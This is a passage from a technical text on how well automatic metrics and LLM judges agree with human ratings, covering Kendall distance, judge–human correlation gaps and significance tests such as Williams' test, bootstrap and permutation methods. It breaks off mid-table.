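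Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, collected about 270,000 scores from nine datasets of dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translations. On seven of the datasets, they compared 13 automatic metrics, including BLEU, BERTScore and five versions of ROUGE. People had rated the same outputs on one to six criteria, such as readability and fidelity to the content.

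Their measure looks only at how two scores rank systems. For each source text, the researchers rank the systems' outputs by one score and then by the other, and count the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. This share is the normalised Kendall distance, $d_\tau$. They then average it over all *U* source texts:

$$C(m_0, m_1) = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U} d_\tau(\sigma_u^{m_0}, \sigma_u^{m_1}), \qquad \tau = 1 - 2d_\tau$$

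Here $\sigma_u^{m}$ is the ranking of the systems on text *u* by score *m*. A distance of 0 means the same order, 1 means the reverse order, and unrelated rankings average 0.5. Metric A in the five-answer example has a tau of 0.6, so its distance from the human ratings is 0.2. The last column below gives the Pearson correlation that each tau would correspond to if the scores were normally distributed.

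| Comparison | Average distance | Kendall's tau | Approximate Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| An automatic metric and a human criterion | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Out of 100 pairs of outputs, two automatic metrics would put 80 in the same order, and a metric and a human criterion would do so for 65, where chance alone would give 50.

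Near-duplicate metrics explain little of this. Thirteen metrics make 78 pairs, and only ten of those pair one version of ROUGE with another. Even if all five versions of ROUGE had ranked the systems identically, the other 68 pairs would have an average distance of 0.23, given the overall average of 0.20. That is still far below 0.35.

Colombo and colleagues then tested whether combining the metrics would predict human ratings better. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on all the automatic metrics, using four-fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this until each fifth had served as test data. On the test data, tau between the predictions and the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Adding the metrics in order of release, from BLEU to the neural metrics, raised the correlation only slightly at each step. The model predicted human ratings on one criterion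 much better from the ratings on the other criteria, and adding the automatic metrics to those ratings hardly helped.

The human figures are distances between criteria, not between raters. The 0.16 between readability and fidelity doesn't measure how closely two people agree on readability, so it can't show how much of the 0.35 is noise in the ratings. It also comes from only six datasets, since the other three had a single human criterion. The researchers suggest that the human criteria are close because good systems tend to be good at everything. Another possibility is that a rater's overall impression of a text affects their score on every criterion, which would make the scores more alike than the qualities they measure.

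Human and automatic scores were all much more alike on three summarisation datasets that the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) produced between 2008 and 2011 than on newer summarisation data. Many developers had built their metrics on the TAC datasets, so validating a metric on data its developers used is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

The researchers proposed that developers should aim for metrics that correlate with people and differ from existing metrics, with difference measured as the average distance from those metrics. Distance alone doesn't show that a metric is useful. A metric that gave random scores would have a distance of about 0.5 from every other metric, and BLEU with its sign reversed would have a distance of 1 from BLEU while containing the same information. A new metric is a useful addition if it predicts the part of the human ratings that the existing ones miss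 (see the section on adding a second metric or judge).

None of these metrics was an LLM judge. Colombo and colleagues explain in the version published in 2023 that they left out metrics based on GPT-3 and GPT-4 because of their cost and undisclosed training data.

### LLM judges on subjective and checkable rubrics

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the same three relationships for five LLM judges: GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges scored the Indian-language answers that three people had rated (see the section on collecting human ratings). The three rubrics were task quality (whether an answer met the question's verifiable requirements), linguistic acceptability (whether it was grammatical and natural to a native speaker) and hallucinations (a yes-or-no decision on whether it contained unsupported content).

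All the correlations below are averages over pairs, such as one judge with one person:

| Rubric | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they correlated with people much less than people correlated with each other. Comparing only agreement among judges with agreement among people would therefore make the judges look as good as human raters.

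#### The angle measure

The researchers also express each correlation as an angle between two sets of scores, using the picture of arrows from the previous section. For one rubric,

$$\cos\theta = |r|, \qquad 1 - \cos^2\theta = 1 - r^2$$

and $1 - r^2$ is the share of the variance in the human ratings that a straight-line prediction from the judge's scores leaves unexplained. An angle of 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. Because of the absolute value, a judge that ranked answers in reverse would get the same angle as one that ranked them correctly, so the sign of *r* needs a separate check.

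With a matched reference, the angle for task quality was only 4.3° wider for the judges than for a held-out person. The gap was larger on linguistic acceptability, where the angles were 75.4° for the judges and 64.4° for the person (correlations of 0.25 and 0.43), and on hallucinations, where they were 73.1° and 63.8°.

The judges did better than chance even on the subjective rubrics. When the researchers shuffled the human ratings among the answers, the angle averaged 88.6° to 88.7°, slightly under 90° because random data usually have a small correlation. With the unshuffled ratings, all 15 combinations of judge and rubric had a smaller angle than in any of the 500 shuffles.

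For a single rubric, the angle gives the same information as the correlation. It is useful for comparing several rubrics or judges at once. In the study, for example, a regression on all five judges' scores left unexplained 55% of the variance in the three people's mean rating for task quality and about 80% for each subjective rubric.

#### Whether noisy ratings explain the gap

Some of that unexplained variance is rater noise, which no metric could predict. By the Spearman–Brown formula, noise makes up about 27% of the variance in the mean rating on task quality and 37% on the two subjective rubrics. The five judges together therefore explained about 61% of the predictable variance on task quality, but only about a third on the subjective rubrics.

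Noise also fails to explain why the judges fell so far behind people on the subjective rubrics. By the attenuation formula, if noise in the human ratings were the only difference between the rubrics, the judges' correlation with one person on linguistic acceptability would be

$$0.418 \times \sqrt{0.357/0.474} = 0.363$$

which is slightly *above* the human–human correlation. The same calculation gives 0.366 for hallucinations. The judges also agreed less with one another on these rubrics, and allowing for that as well lowers both predictions to about 0.30. The observed values were 0.207 and 0.239, so something other than noise must be responsible for part of the gap.

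The most likely explanation is the one from the previous section, that the judges share a preference people don't have. The researchers' examples suggest what that preference might be. All five judges and all three people gave full marks to an answer listing the documents needed to open a bank account. The judges' ratings differed from people's on health questions that involved cost, access to care or distress, where the judges rewarded medical accuracy without accounting for whether the advice suited the person asking. The researchers chose these examples by hand and describe them as illustrations, not evidence.

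They also looked for a warning sign that researchers could compute before running any judge. It is the participation ratio of the three raters' scores,

$$d_R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the scores along their independent directions. The ratio was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.3 to 2.5 for the subjective rubrics. But if all three raters have equal spread and correlate equally at *r*, the formula reduces to $3/(1 + 2r^2)$, so the ratio mostly repeats the human–human correlation. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain rater agreement predicted the judges' angles about as well. A low human–human correlation on a rubric is therefore a reason to check judges more carefully there, although the ratio didn't predict which subjective cases would be worst.

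#### How far the result extends

The contrast between subjective and checkable rubrics depends on a single checkable rubric. Classing the hallucinations rubric as subjective is also debatable, since it seems a rater could check for unsupported content. The judges were prompted to rely on general knowledge and not look anything up, which may have made that rubric harder to apply consistently.

The effect varied greatly by language. The judge–judge correlation exceeded the judge–human correlation by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. Each language had 60 to 300 answers, too few to explain such differences. The judges were also a mix of older and mid-range models.

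A second dataset, of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, seems to show a wider gap. Fourteen judges correlated with one another at 0.180 and with people at 0.093. When they chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. This evidence is weaker than the first dataset's because there is no figure for how well people agreed with one another. Without one, we can't tell whether the low correlations with people come from very noisy human labels.

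### Judges of two different designs

If judges agree because they work the same way, a judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing Jev, the classifier-like model from the previous section, with three LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. Each judge received the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, from nine sets called panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, and seven had mostly graded scales.

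The table gives quadratic weighted kappa on the graded criteria. The third column averages the agreement between pairs of the four judges, and the fourth averages each judge's agreement with the human label, which is the raters' mean score rounded to a level. The last column shows how well one rater agreed with the rounded mean of the others.

| Panel | Raters per item | Judge–judge | Judge–label | One rater with the others |
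|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot turns (FED) | 5 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | one released label | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 3 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a topic (USR) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in character (USR) | 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

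The judge–judge figure is higher than the judge–label figure on every panel. This stayed true when the LLM judges read a whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, when the researchers used each company's more expensive model, and when Perplexity's Decider replaced Jev.

The last column supports a more favourable reading of the judges. On four panels they matched the label better than a typical rater matched the other raters, and they came close on the in-character replies. By this measure alone, they clearly failed only on the essays.

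Rao and Callison-Burch warn that this human figure is not a ceiling. A held-out rater is compared with a mean of one fewer rating than the judges are, which is a noisier target. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that the extra rating raises the judges' figures by 5% to 10% on those four panels. Correcting for it would shrink the judges' leads but wouldn't reverse any of them.

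#### Noise and a shared offset

The ratio from the previous section gives a rough check on how much of this pattern comes from noisy labels, and would be 1 if noise explained all of it. With label reliability estimated from the last column, the ratio is between about 0.6 and 0.8 on the five panels with three or five raters and 0.36 on the essays.

A shared offset also lowers weighted kappa, and it shows most clearly on the essays. On the six traits the essay raters scored, such as grammar and vocabulary, Jev gave the same level as the label only 13.4% of the time. It scored too low in 99.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Adding one level to all its scores after the fact raised exact agreement to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% of a human rater. Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did. Its Spearman correlation with the raters' mean, averaged over the traits, was 0.481, and one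 rater's correlation with the other was 0.483. (The comparison favours Jev, since a mean of two ratings is less noisy than one.)

On the essays too, the offset explains only part of the disagreement. After the shift, Jev's weighted kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.34. It was still well below the raters' 0.50 because Jev used too narrow a range of levels. On the replies about a topic, the judges had almost no offset but still agreed more with one another (0.65) than with the label (0.53).

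Grading conventions missing from the judges' rubric may explain the offset (see the section on rubrics), and the USR replies offer some evidence. Raters used the same wording to rate how engaging a reply was in both sets, but they gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings of the replies in character and only 34.7% for the replies about a topic. The judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the labels on the replies in character and at most 0.31 below on the replies about a topic. The raters were probably comparing replies with others in the same set, which a judge that reads one reply at a time can't do.

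#### Repeated errors

Judges with a shared offset would make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's baseline for independent errors allows for this, because a generally harsh judge often gives the same low level on other items too.

In the previous section, 96.0% of LLM verdicts (242 of 252) repeated Jev's error, against an expected 50.3%. Those verdicts covered only Jev's 12 most confident errors on each graded panel, which are the errors on which the judges are most alike. Over all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated 58% to 68%, depending on the panel, against an expected 27% to 54%. The excess was smallest on the essays, where the offset explained most of the repeats.

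Disagreement among the raters could also explain this, since people had split on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several human ratings. But split opinions can't easily explain the results from a small, separate sample from HealthBench, the panel of health-related chatbot replies. Physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors in that sample, and the LLM judges still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when 10 were expected.

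Some of the "errors" also look like faults in the labels. One LFQA answer included the false claim that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of the three crowd workers rated the answer entirely accurate, while Jev and the three LLM judges rated it partially accurate, and the LLM judges cited the false claim in their explanations. In the USR data, one criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but for 18 replies the data contained no fact. The raters passed all 18 and Jev failed 16, and the LLM judges explained that there was no fact to use. Correct judgments can therefore lower a metric's correlation with human ratings, so researchers should read a sample of the disagreements before blaming the metric.

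The result for the Decider was similar but weaker. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. On the essays, they repeated slightly fewer of these errors than expected. They also got all of those items wrong, but often by giving an even lower score than the Decider had.

Shared training data could be one reason judges of different designs make the same errors. The code that Perplexity released for the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the LLM judges, to label part of the Decider's training data. Jev's maker hasn't disclosed its training data, so it's unclear whether the same is true of Jev.

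The panels were also small samples, with only 25 whole dialogues in one of them.

### Cases where judges match both each other and people

The clearest cases of LLM judges matching people are on questions with a checkable answer. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database entries refer to the same thing. The paper's two authors independently scored 102 pairs under three versions of the prompt, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.967. Three judges correlated with the authors' agreed scores at 0.860 (GPT-4o mini), 0.893 (GPT-4o) and 0.920 (Claude Opus 4.7).

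Two judges that correlate with the same human scores at 0.893 and 0.920 must correlate with each other at 0.645 or more, by the interval from the previous section.

The test was easier than many real ones. About half the pairs were true matches, so most items should fall near one end of the scale or the other, which raises every correlation. The authors also did the rating themselves, and they knew their rubric better than outside raters would. Even so, the result is consistent with the figures for task quality in the Indian-language data and for the two judges in *CulturalRiddles*, which also checked answers for correctness.

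A close match between judge–judge and human–human agreement isn't enough to identify such a case. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, the average pairwise correlation on 200 items was 0.79 among three LLM judges and 0.77 among three people. Judge–judge and human–human agreement were just as close on linguistic acceptability in the Indian-language data, but there the judges' correlation with people was only 58% of the human level.

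Judges can also match people well overall and still share a bias. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning in language models, used a Gemma model and a Qwen model to decide whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. Three people gave 105 labels to 65 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. Gemma's verdicts matched 85.7% of the labels (kappa 0.72), and Qwen's matched 86.7% (kappa 0.73).

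When the judges disagreed with people, they were nearly always stricter, Gemma in 13 of 15 cases and Qwen in 12 of 14. People rated 59.0% of the responses as following the norm, while the judges' figures were 48.6% and 49.5%. Averaging the two judges would therefore give a figure about ten points below the human one, and their agreement with each other would not reveal this gap.

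## Testing whether one metric follows people better than a similar one

Suppose that on 100 answers, metric 1 correlates with human ratings at 0.60 and metric 2 at 0.50. Another 100 answers would give somewhat different figures, so a team choosing between the metrics needs to know whether metric 1 would probably still be ahead. That depends partly on how strongly the two metrics correlate with each other.

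### Why separate confidence intervals mislead

The Fisher approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.71 for metric 1 and 0.34 to 0.63 for metric 2. These intervals overlap, but the data may still separate the metrics, because both correlations come from the same answers and the same human ratings. If the sample happens to contain many answers that are easy to grade, both correlations rise, and the gap between them changes less than either one does. Checking for overlap ignores this because it treats the correlations as if they came from two unrelated sets of answers.

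For normally distributed scores, the standard errors of the two correlations are about 0.064 and 0.075. If their sampling errors were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.064² + 0.075²), or 0.099, about as large as the gap. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.9, the sampling errors of the two metric–human correlations correlate at about 0.86, and the standard error of the gap falls to 0.038. If the metrics correlate at 0.3, the standard error is 0.091.

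Another common mistake is to test each correlation against zero and prefer the metric whose correlation is significant. Graham and Baldwin (2014) explain why in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*. With 100 answers, a correlation of 0.22 differs significantly from zero (*p* = 0.03) and one of 0.17 doesn't (*p* = 0.09), but the difference of 0.05 between them could easily be due to chance.

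### Williams' test

Graham and Baldwin brought a test that E. J. Williams published in 1959 to the evaluation of translation metrics. Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, later applied it to metrics for image captions. Its null hypothesis is that both metrics have the same correlation with people in the population from which the answers come. The test statistic uses all three correlations:

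$$t = \frac{(r_{1H}-r_{2H})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\dfrac{n-1}{n-3}+\dfrac{(r_{1H}+r_{2H})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1-r_{12}^2-r_{1H}^2-r_{2H}^2+2r_{12}r_{1H}r_{2H}$$

$r_{1H}$ and $r_{2H}$ are the metrics' correlations with the human ratings, $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other, and *n* is the number of answers. The researcher compares *t* with a *t* distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. *K* is 1 when the three sets of scores are uncorrelated and 0 when two of them predict the third exactly.

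If the metrics in the example correlate at 0.9, then

$$K = 1 - 0.81 - 0.36 - 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.12$$

The numerator is 0.1 × √(99 × 1.9) = 1.371. The denominator is √(0.24 × 99/97 + 0.3025 × 0.001) = 0.495. So *t* is 2.77 with 97 degrees of freedom, and the gap is significant.

If the metrics correlate at 0.3, *K* is 0.48, the numerator is 1.134, the denominator is 1.041, and *t* is 1.09. The same gap on the same number of answers is no longer significant. Other values of the metric–metric correlation give these results:

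| Correlation between the metrics | *t* | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 1.94 | 0.055 |
| 0.90 | 2.77 | 0.007 |
| 0.95 | 4.05 | 0.0001 |

The row for 0.80 shows why the researcher must choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the data. A one-sided test, which checks only whether metric 1 is better, would halve the *p*-value to 0.027. Graham and Baldwin used one-sided tests because they wanted to rank metrics.

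The three correlations also need consistent signs. If lower scores are better on a metric, as when it counts errors, the researcher should reverse the sign of its scores before computing the correlations. Graham and Baldwin add that two metrics that both correlate positively with human ratings must correlate positively with each other, but correlation isn't transitive, so the researcher has to measure the correlation between the metrics.

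### Small gaps between near-duplicates

A study needs far fewer answers to detect a given gap between two metrics' correlations with human ratings when the metrics are similar. If the observed correlations are 0.60 and 0.50, the gap becomes significant in a two-sided test at about 54 answers when the metrics correlate with each other at 0.9, and at about 320 when they correlate at 0.3. Those samples are too small for planning, because the observed gap will fall short of a true gap of 0.10 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size requires about 110 answers when the metrics correlate at 0.9 and 650 when they correlate at 0.3.

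The same property can make trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose two versions of ROUGE correlate with each other at 0.99 and with human ratings of 1,000 answers at 0.60 and 0.59. Williams' test gives a *t* of 2.79, slightly higher than in the first example, though the gap is one-tenth the size. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.003 to 0.017. The first version is very probably better, but hardly anyone using the two would notice the difference.

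A significant gap also doesn't show that either metric is good. If the two versions had correlations of 0.20 and 0.19 with human ratings, *t* would still be 2.28 and *p* would be 0.02. A report should give both correlations, the gap, a confidence interval for the gap, and the *p*-value.

### What the test assumes

Williams' test assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Exact match gives only 0 or 1, and many human ratings have only five levels, so the assumption often fails.

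It also assumes that the *n* items are independent, but answers to the same question aren't (see the section on question types). If five systems each answer 100 questions, entering *n* = 500 therefore overstates the evidence. At the system level, *n* is the number of systems, which is often below 20.

The test is also less likely to detect a given difference between metrics when their correlations with human ratings are moderate. Suppose there are 16 systems and two metrics that correlate with each other at 0.95. If their correlations with human ratings are 0.95 and 0.90, *t* is 1.82, but if they are 0.65 and 0.60, *t* is only 0.75. Translation metrics often have system-level correlations near 0.9, while summarisation metrics usually don't.

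### Bootstrap and permutation tests

Resampling methods avoid the assumption of normality and work with any correlation coefficient. The paired bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw *n* answers at random with replacement, keeping each answer's human rating and both metric scores together.
2. Compute both metric–human correlations on the drawn answers and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an interval for the gap.

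A permutation test first puts the two metrics' scores on a common scale. It then goes through the answers, swapping the two scores for each with probability one half, and recomputes the gap between the metrics' correlations with human ratings. If the metrics were interchangeable, swapping their scores would make no difference on average. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger gap than the original scores do.

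When several systems answer the same questions, the researcher must also choose what to resample. Resampling whole questions tests whether the result would hold for the same systems on new questions, and resampling whole systems tests whether it would hold for new systems on the same questions.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared these choices on three sets of human ratings. They split the systems and the documents in half at random, computed a 95% interval for one metric's correlation on the first half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the second. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how often it did for system-level Pearson correlations:

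| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | CNN/DailyMail (16 systems) | CNN/DailyMail (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher approximation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap over documents | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap over systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both systems and documents, because the resulting intervals came closest to containing the correlation in the second half of the data 95% of the time. This is sensible for predicting a metric's correlation on new data, but 95% is too high a standard for an ordinary confidence interval. The second half has its own sampling error, so a correct 95% interval would contain its correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the Fisher approximation did reasonably well on the two news datasets. Resampling only documents gave intervals that were clearly too narrow,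 which suggests that the choice of systems contributes more uncertainty than the choice of documents.

The intervals from resampling both were wide. On the 16 CNN/DailyMail systems, the interval for the system-level Kendall's tau between ROUGE-2 and human ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that ROUGE-2 could therefore order between 9% and 54% of system pairs wrongly. On TAC 2008, which had more systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

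#### Which test finds real differences

To measure power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, Deutsch and colleagues needed two metrics, one known to be better than the other. They made a worse version of ROUGE-1 by computing it on only a random share of each summary's words. In 1,000 trials on the 16-system dataset, they counted how often each test detected that the full version was better.

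The permutation test that swapped scores one summary at a time had the highest power throughout. At the system level, the paired bootstrap and Williams' test almost never found the difference. Deutsch and colleagues think Williams' test failed because ROUGE-1's correlations with human ratings were modest, about 0.6 over systems. To check this, they took the 2019 results for German-to-English translation, where the metrics' correlations averaged 0.9 and Williams' test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When they lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, the test found only three.

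The permutation test's advantage is harder to interpret because the simulation didn't count false alarms. When scores are swapped at random within each system and averaged over 100 summaries, the two shuffled metrics become nearly the same mixture of the originals. The gap between their correlations with human ratings is therefore small, and the real gap can look significant even if it depends on which 16 systems were in the study. Swapping all of a system's scores together avoids this problem and is safer for claims about new systems, though it will detect fewer differences.

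### A test for rank correlations

Researchers who report Spearman's rho can use the Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test, which also takes the metric–metric correlation into account. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, used it to compare metrics that predict how much damage people see in compressed images. The test converts each metric–human correlation with the Fisher transformation, $z = \tanh^{-1}(r)$, and computes

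$$Z = (z_1 - z_2)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-r_{12})h}}$$

$$h = \frac{1-f\bar{r}^2}{1-\bar{r}^2}, \qquad f = \frac{1-r_{12}}{2(1-\bar{r}^2)}, \qquad \bar{r}^2 = \frac{r_{1H}^2+r_{2H}^2}{2}$$

The researcher compares *Z* with a standard normal distribution. If two metrics correlate with human ratings at 0.60 and 0.50 over 100 answers, *Z* is 2.67 when the metrics correlate with each other at 0.9 and 1.08 when they correlate at 0.3. These values are close to the results of Williams' test.

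The formula treats rho as a Pearson correlation, but rho has a somewhat larger sampling error, especially when it is high, so the test probably finds differences slightly too often. Mohammadi and colleagues' data also violate the assumption of independent items. Their 300 compressed images came from only five source photographs, so the evidence about other photographs is much weaker than *n* = 300 implies. A bootstrap over source photographs would better account for this, though five is very few to resample.

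### Comparing many metrics

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of metrics. Eighteen metrics make 153 pairs, and if all of them followed human ratings equally well, tests at the 5% level would still find about eight differences on average. *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015) criticised summarisation research for evaluating many metric variants without testing whether one was significantly better than another. The 192 variants in the title would make 18,336 pairs.

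The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 12 tests at the 5% level would each need a *p*-value below 0.0042. This limits the chance of even one false positive, but it also makes the tests more likely to miss real differences. Researchers can make the correction less strict by planning fewer comparisons, for example by testing each new metric only against the one already in use.

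#### Choosing on one set and confirming on another

When many metrics are compared, the highest correlation is usually due partly to chance (see the section on question types), even if the metrics are near-duplicates. If ten metrics each had a true correlation of 0.60 with human ratings and every pair of them correlated at 0.9, the highest correlation measured on 100 answers would still average about 0.64.

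A cleaner design uses one set of human-rated answers to choose the best candidate metric and a second set, with different questions, to test that candidate once against the current metric. This single planned test needs no correction for the earlier comparisons, and the difference in correlation on the second set is a fair estimate of the improvement.

#### Ties at the top

The yearly translation metrics task has often ended with several winners, because it counts every metric that no other metric significantly beats as a winner. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, compared 18 metrics on Chinese-to-English translation using Williams' test over 16 systems. The three highest correlations with human ratings were 0.904, 0.902 and 0.902, and Wei counts nine co-winners.

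A tie of this kind means that the data couldn't separate the metrics, which may still differ. The tie doesn't justify calling the one with 0.904 the best, so it is reasonable to choose among the nine on cost, speed or ease of explanation.

The rule can even pick a bad metric as a winner. Czech to English had only four systems, so Williams' test had one degree of freedom, and a one-sided test needed a *t* above 6.3. The metric AutoDA had a correlation of 0.438 with human ratings, while every other metric had at least 0.902, yet none of them significantly beat it. Bojar and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and AutoDA's weak correlation with the other metrics, which lowered the test's power.

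Counting how many other metrics each one significantly beats is no better as a way to rank them. On English-to-Czech translation, CharacTER, which counts character-level edits, had the highest correlation, 0.981, but significantly beat only one other metric. Two versions of chrF, which compares short character sequences, had lower correlations of 0.976 and 0.974, yet they significantly beat BLEU (0.956) and CharacTER did not. Graham and Baldwin had warned that a metric that correlates strongly with many others gets more powerful tests and therefore more wins.

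Because there were few real systems, Bojar and colleagues also built 10,000 hybrid systems for each language pair, taking each sentence's translation at random from one of two real systems. The larger *n* made the tests far more conclusive. But the Czech-to-English hybrids are all mixtures of the same four systems, so they add little evidence about how the metrics would perform on a fifth system.

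Graham and Baldwin's original analysis of the 2012 task shows that a metric can rank above others without being significantly better. For Spanish to English, the top metric wasn't significantly better than the next four. For a given language pair, only 34% of metrics significantly beat BLEU, and no metric did so for every pair.

### Forty replies from a dialogue study

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, applied Williams' test to a small sample. They studied chatbots that play a character, including one that retrieves short stories to enrich the character's background. Two people and two LLM judges, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the replies from 1 to 5. Over 40 replies, the Pearson correlations with each person's ratings were:

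| | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.487 | 0.571 | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.073 |
| Person 2 | 0.552 | 0.309 | 0.015 | 0.149 | 0.165 |

Comparing each judge with each word-overlap metric, separately for each person, takes 12 tests. Nine had *p*-values below 0.05, and Zhang and Traum conclude that the LLM judges follow people better than word overlap does. But the smallest *p*-value was 0.006, so none of the 12 differences is significant after a Bonferroni correction.

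The 40 replies also weren't independent, since they appear to be two systems' responses to each of 20 dialogues. If the second reply to a dialogue added no new information, the effective *n* would be 20, and the largest *t* among the 12 comparisons would be 1.95, below the 2.11 needed for significance. The true effective sample size is somewhere between 20 and 40. The judges most likely do follow human ratings better than word overlap does, because most of the gaps are large and other studies of open-ended answers have found the same, but this sample can't establish how much better.

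Zhang and Traum's second claim has much weaker support in the data. They describe human and LLM evaluations as statistically indistinguishable because the tests found no significant differences among the correlations between raters. But their table contains an exception. Person 2 correlated with person 1 at 0.555 and with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.309, and the reported *t* for the difference is 2.18 (*p* = 0.035). Williams' formula gives only 1.93 (*p* = 0.06) from the printed correlations. With either value, the difference of 0.25 is close to the smallest that 40 replies can detect, so a judge could follow people considerably less well than another person does and still be described as indistinguishable.

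For a single planned comparison between a judge whose correlation with human ratings is 0.5 and a word-overlap metric whose correlation is 0.1, about 70 different dialogues would give an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two judges' correlations would take several hundred dialogues, unless the judges' scores were very similar. A team with two such judges may prefer to test whether using both predicts the human ratings better than using either one alone.

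## Finding out whether a second metric or judge adds anything

Evaluators often report several metrics, or average the scores of several LLM judges, hoping that one will make up for another's mistakes. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), for example, required more than 10,000 scores for what ten models wrote about 300 patient records, far too many for expert panels. It used the average score of three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Using the median instead made little difference because the judges agreed so closely, which suggests that one judge might have done nearly as well as three.

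These researchers compared their jury with expert panels on 300 scores and found the jury consistently stricter. Many studies can't make that comparison. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation research, found that most papers either ran no human evaluation or never checked whether their automatic and human results correlated.

### The multiple correlation of two metrics with people

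Suppose we predict the human ratings with a weighted sum of two metrics' scores, using the weights that fit best. The correlation between this prediction and the ratings is the multiple correlation, *R*:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{1H}^2 + r_{2H}^2 - 2r_{12}r_{1H}r_{2H}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

If two metrics correlate with human ratings at 0.60 and 0.58 and with each other at 0.95, the numerator of *R*² is 0.36 + 0.3364 − 0.6612 = 0.0352 and the denominator is 0.0975. *R* is then 0.601, so the second metric adds almost nothing to the first one's 0.60. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.50, *R*² is 0.3484/0.75 and *R* is 0.682.

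The partial correlation measures the second metric's contribution directly. We remove from metric 2, and from the human ratings, the part that metric 1 predicts, and correlate what is left:

$$r_{2H\cdot1} = \frac{r_{2H}-r_{12}r_{1H}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{1H}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation also shows where metric 2's correlation with the human ratings falls in the interval from the section on why metrics can agree and still miss the human ratings. A partial correlation of 0 puts it in the middle, 1 puts it at the top and −1 at the bottom. When the two metrics correlate at 0.95, the middle is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so metric 2's 0.58 is barely above it. The partial correlation is related to $R^2$ by $R^2 = r_{1H}^2 + (1-r_{1H}^2)\,r_{2H\cdot1}^2$.

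The last column of this table gives the approximate number of independent answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the partial correlation:

| Correlation between the metrics | Multiple correlation | Partial correlation of metric 2 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
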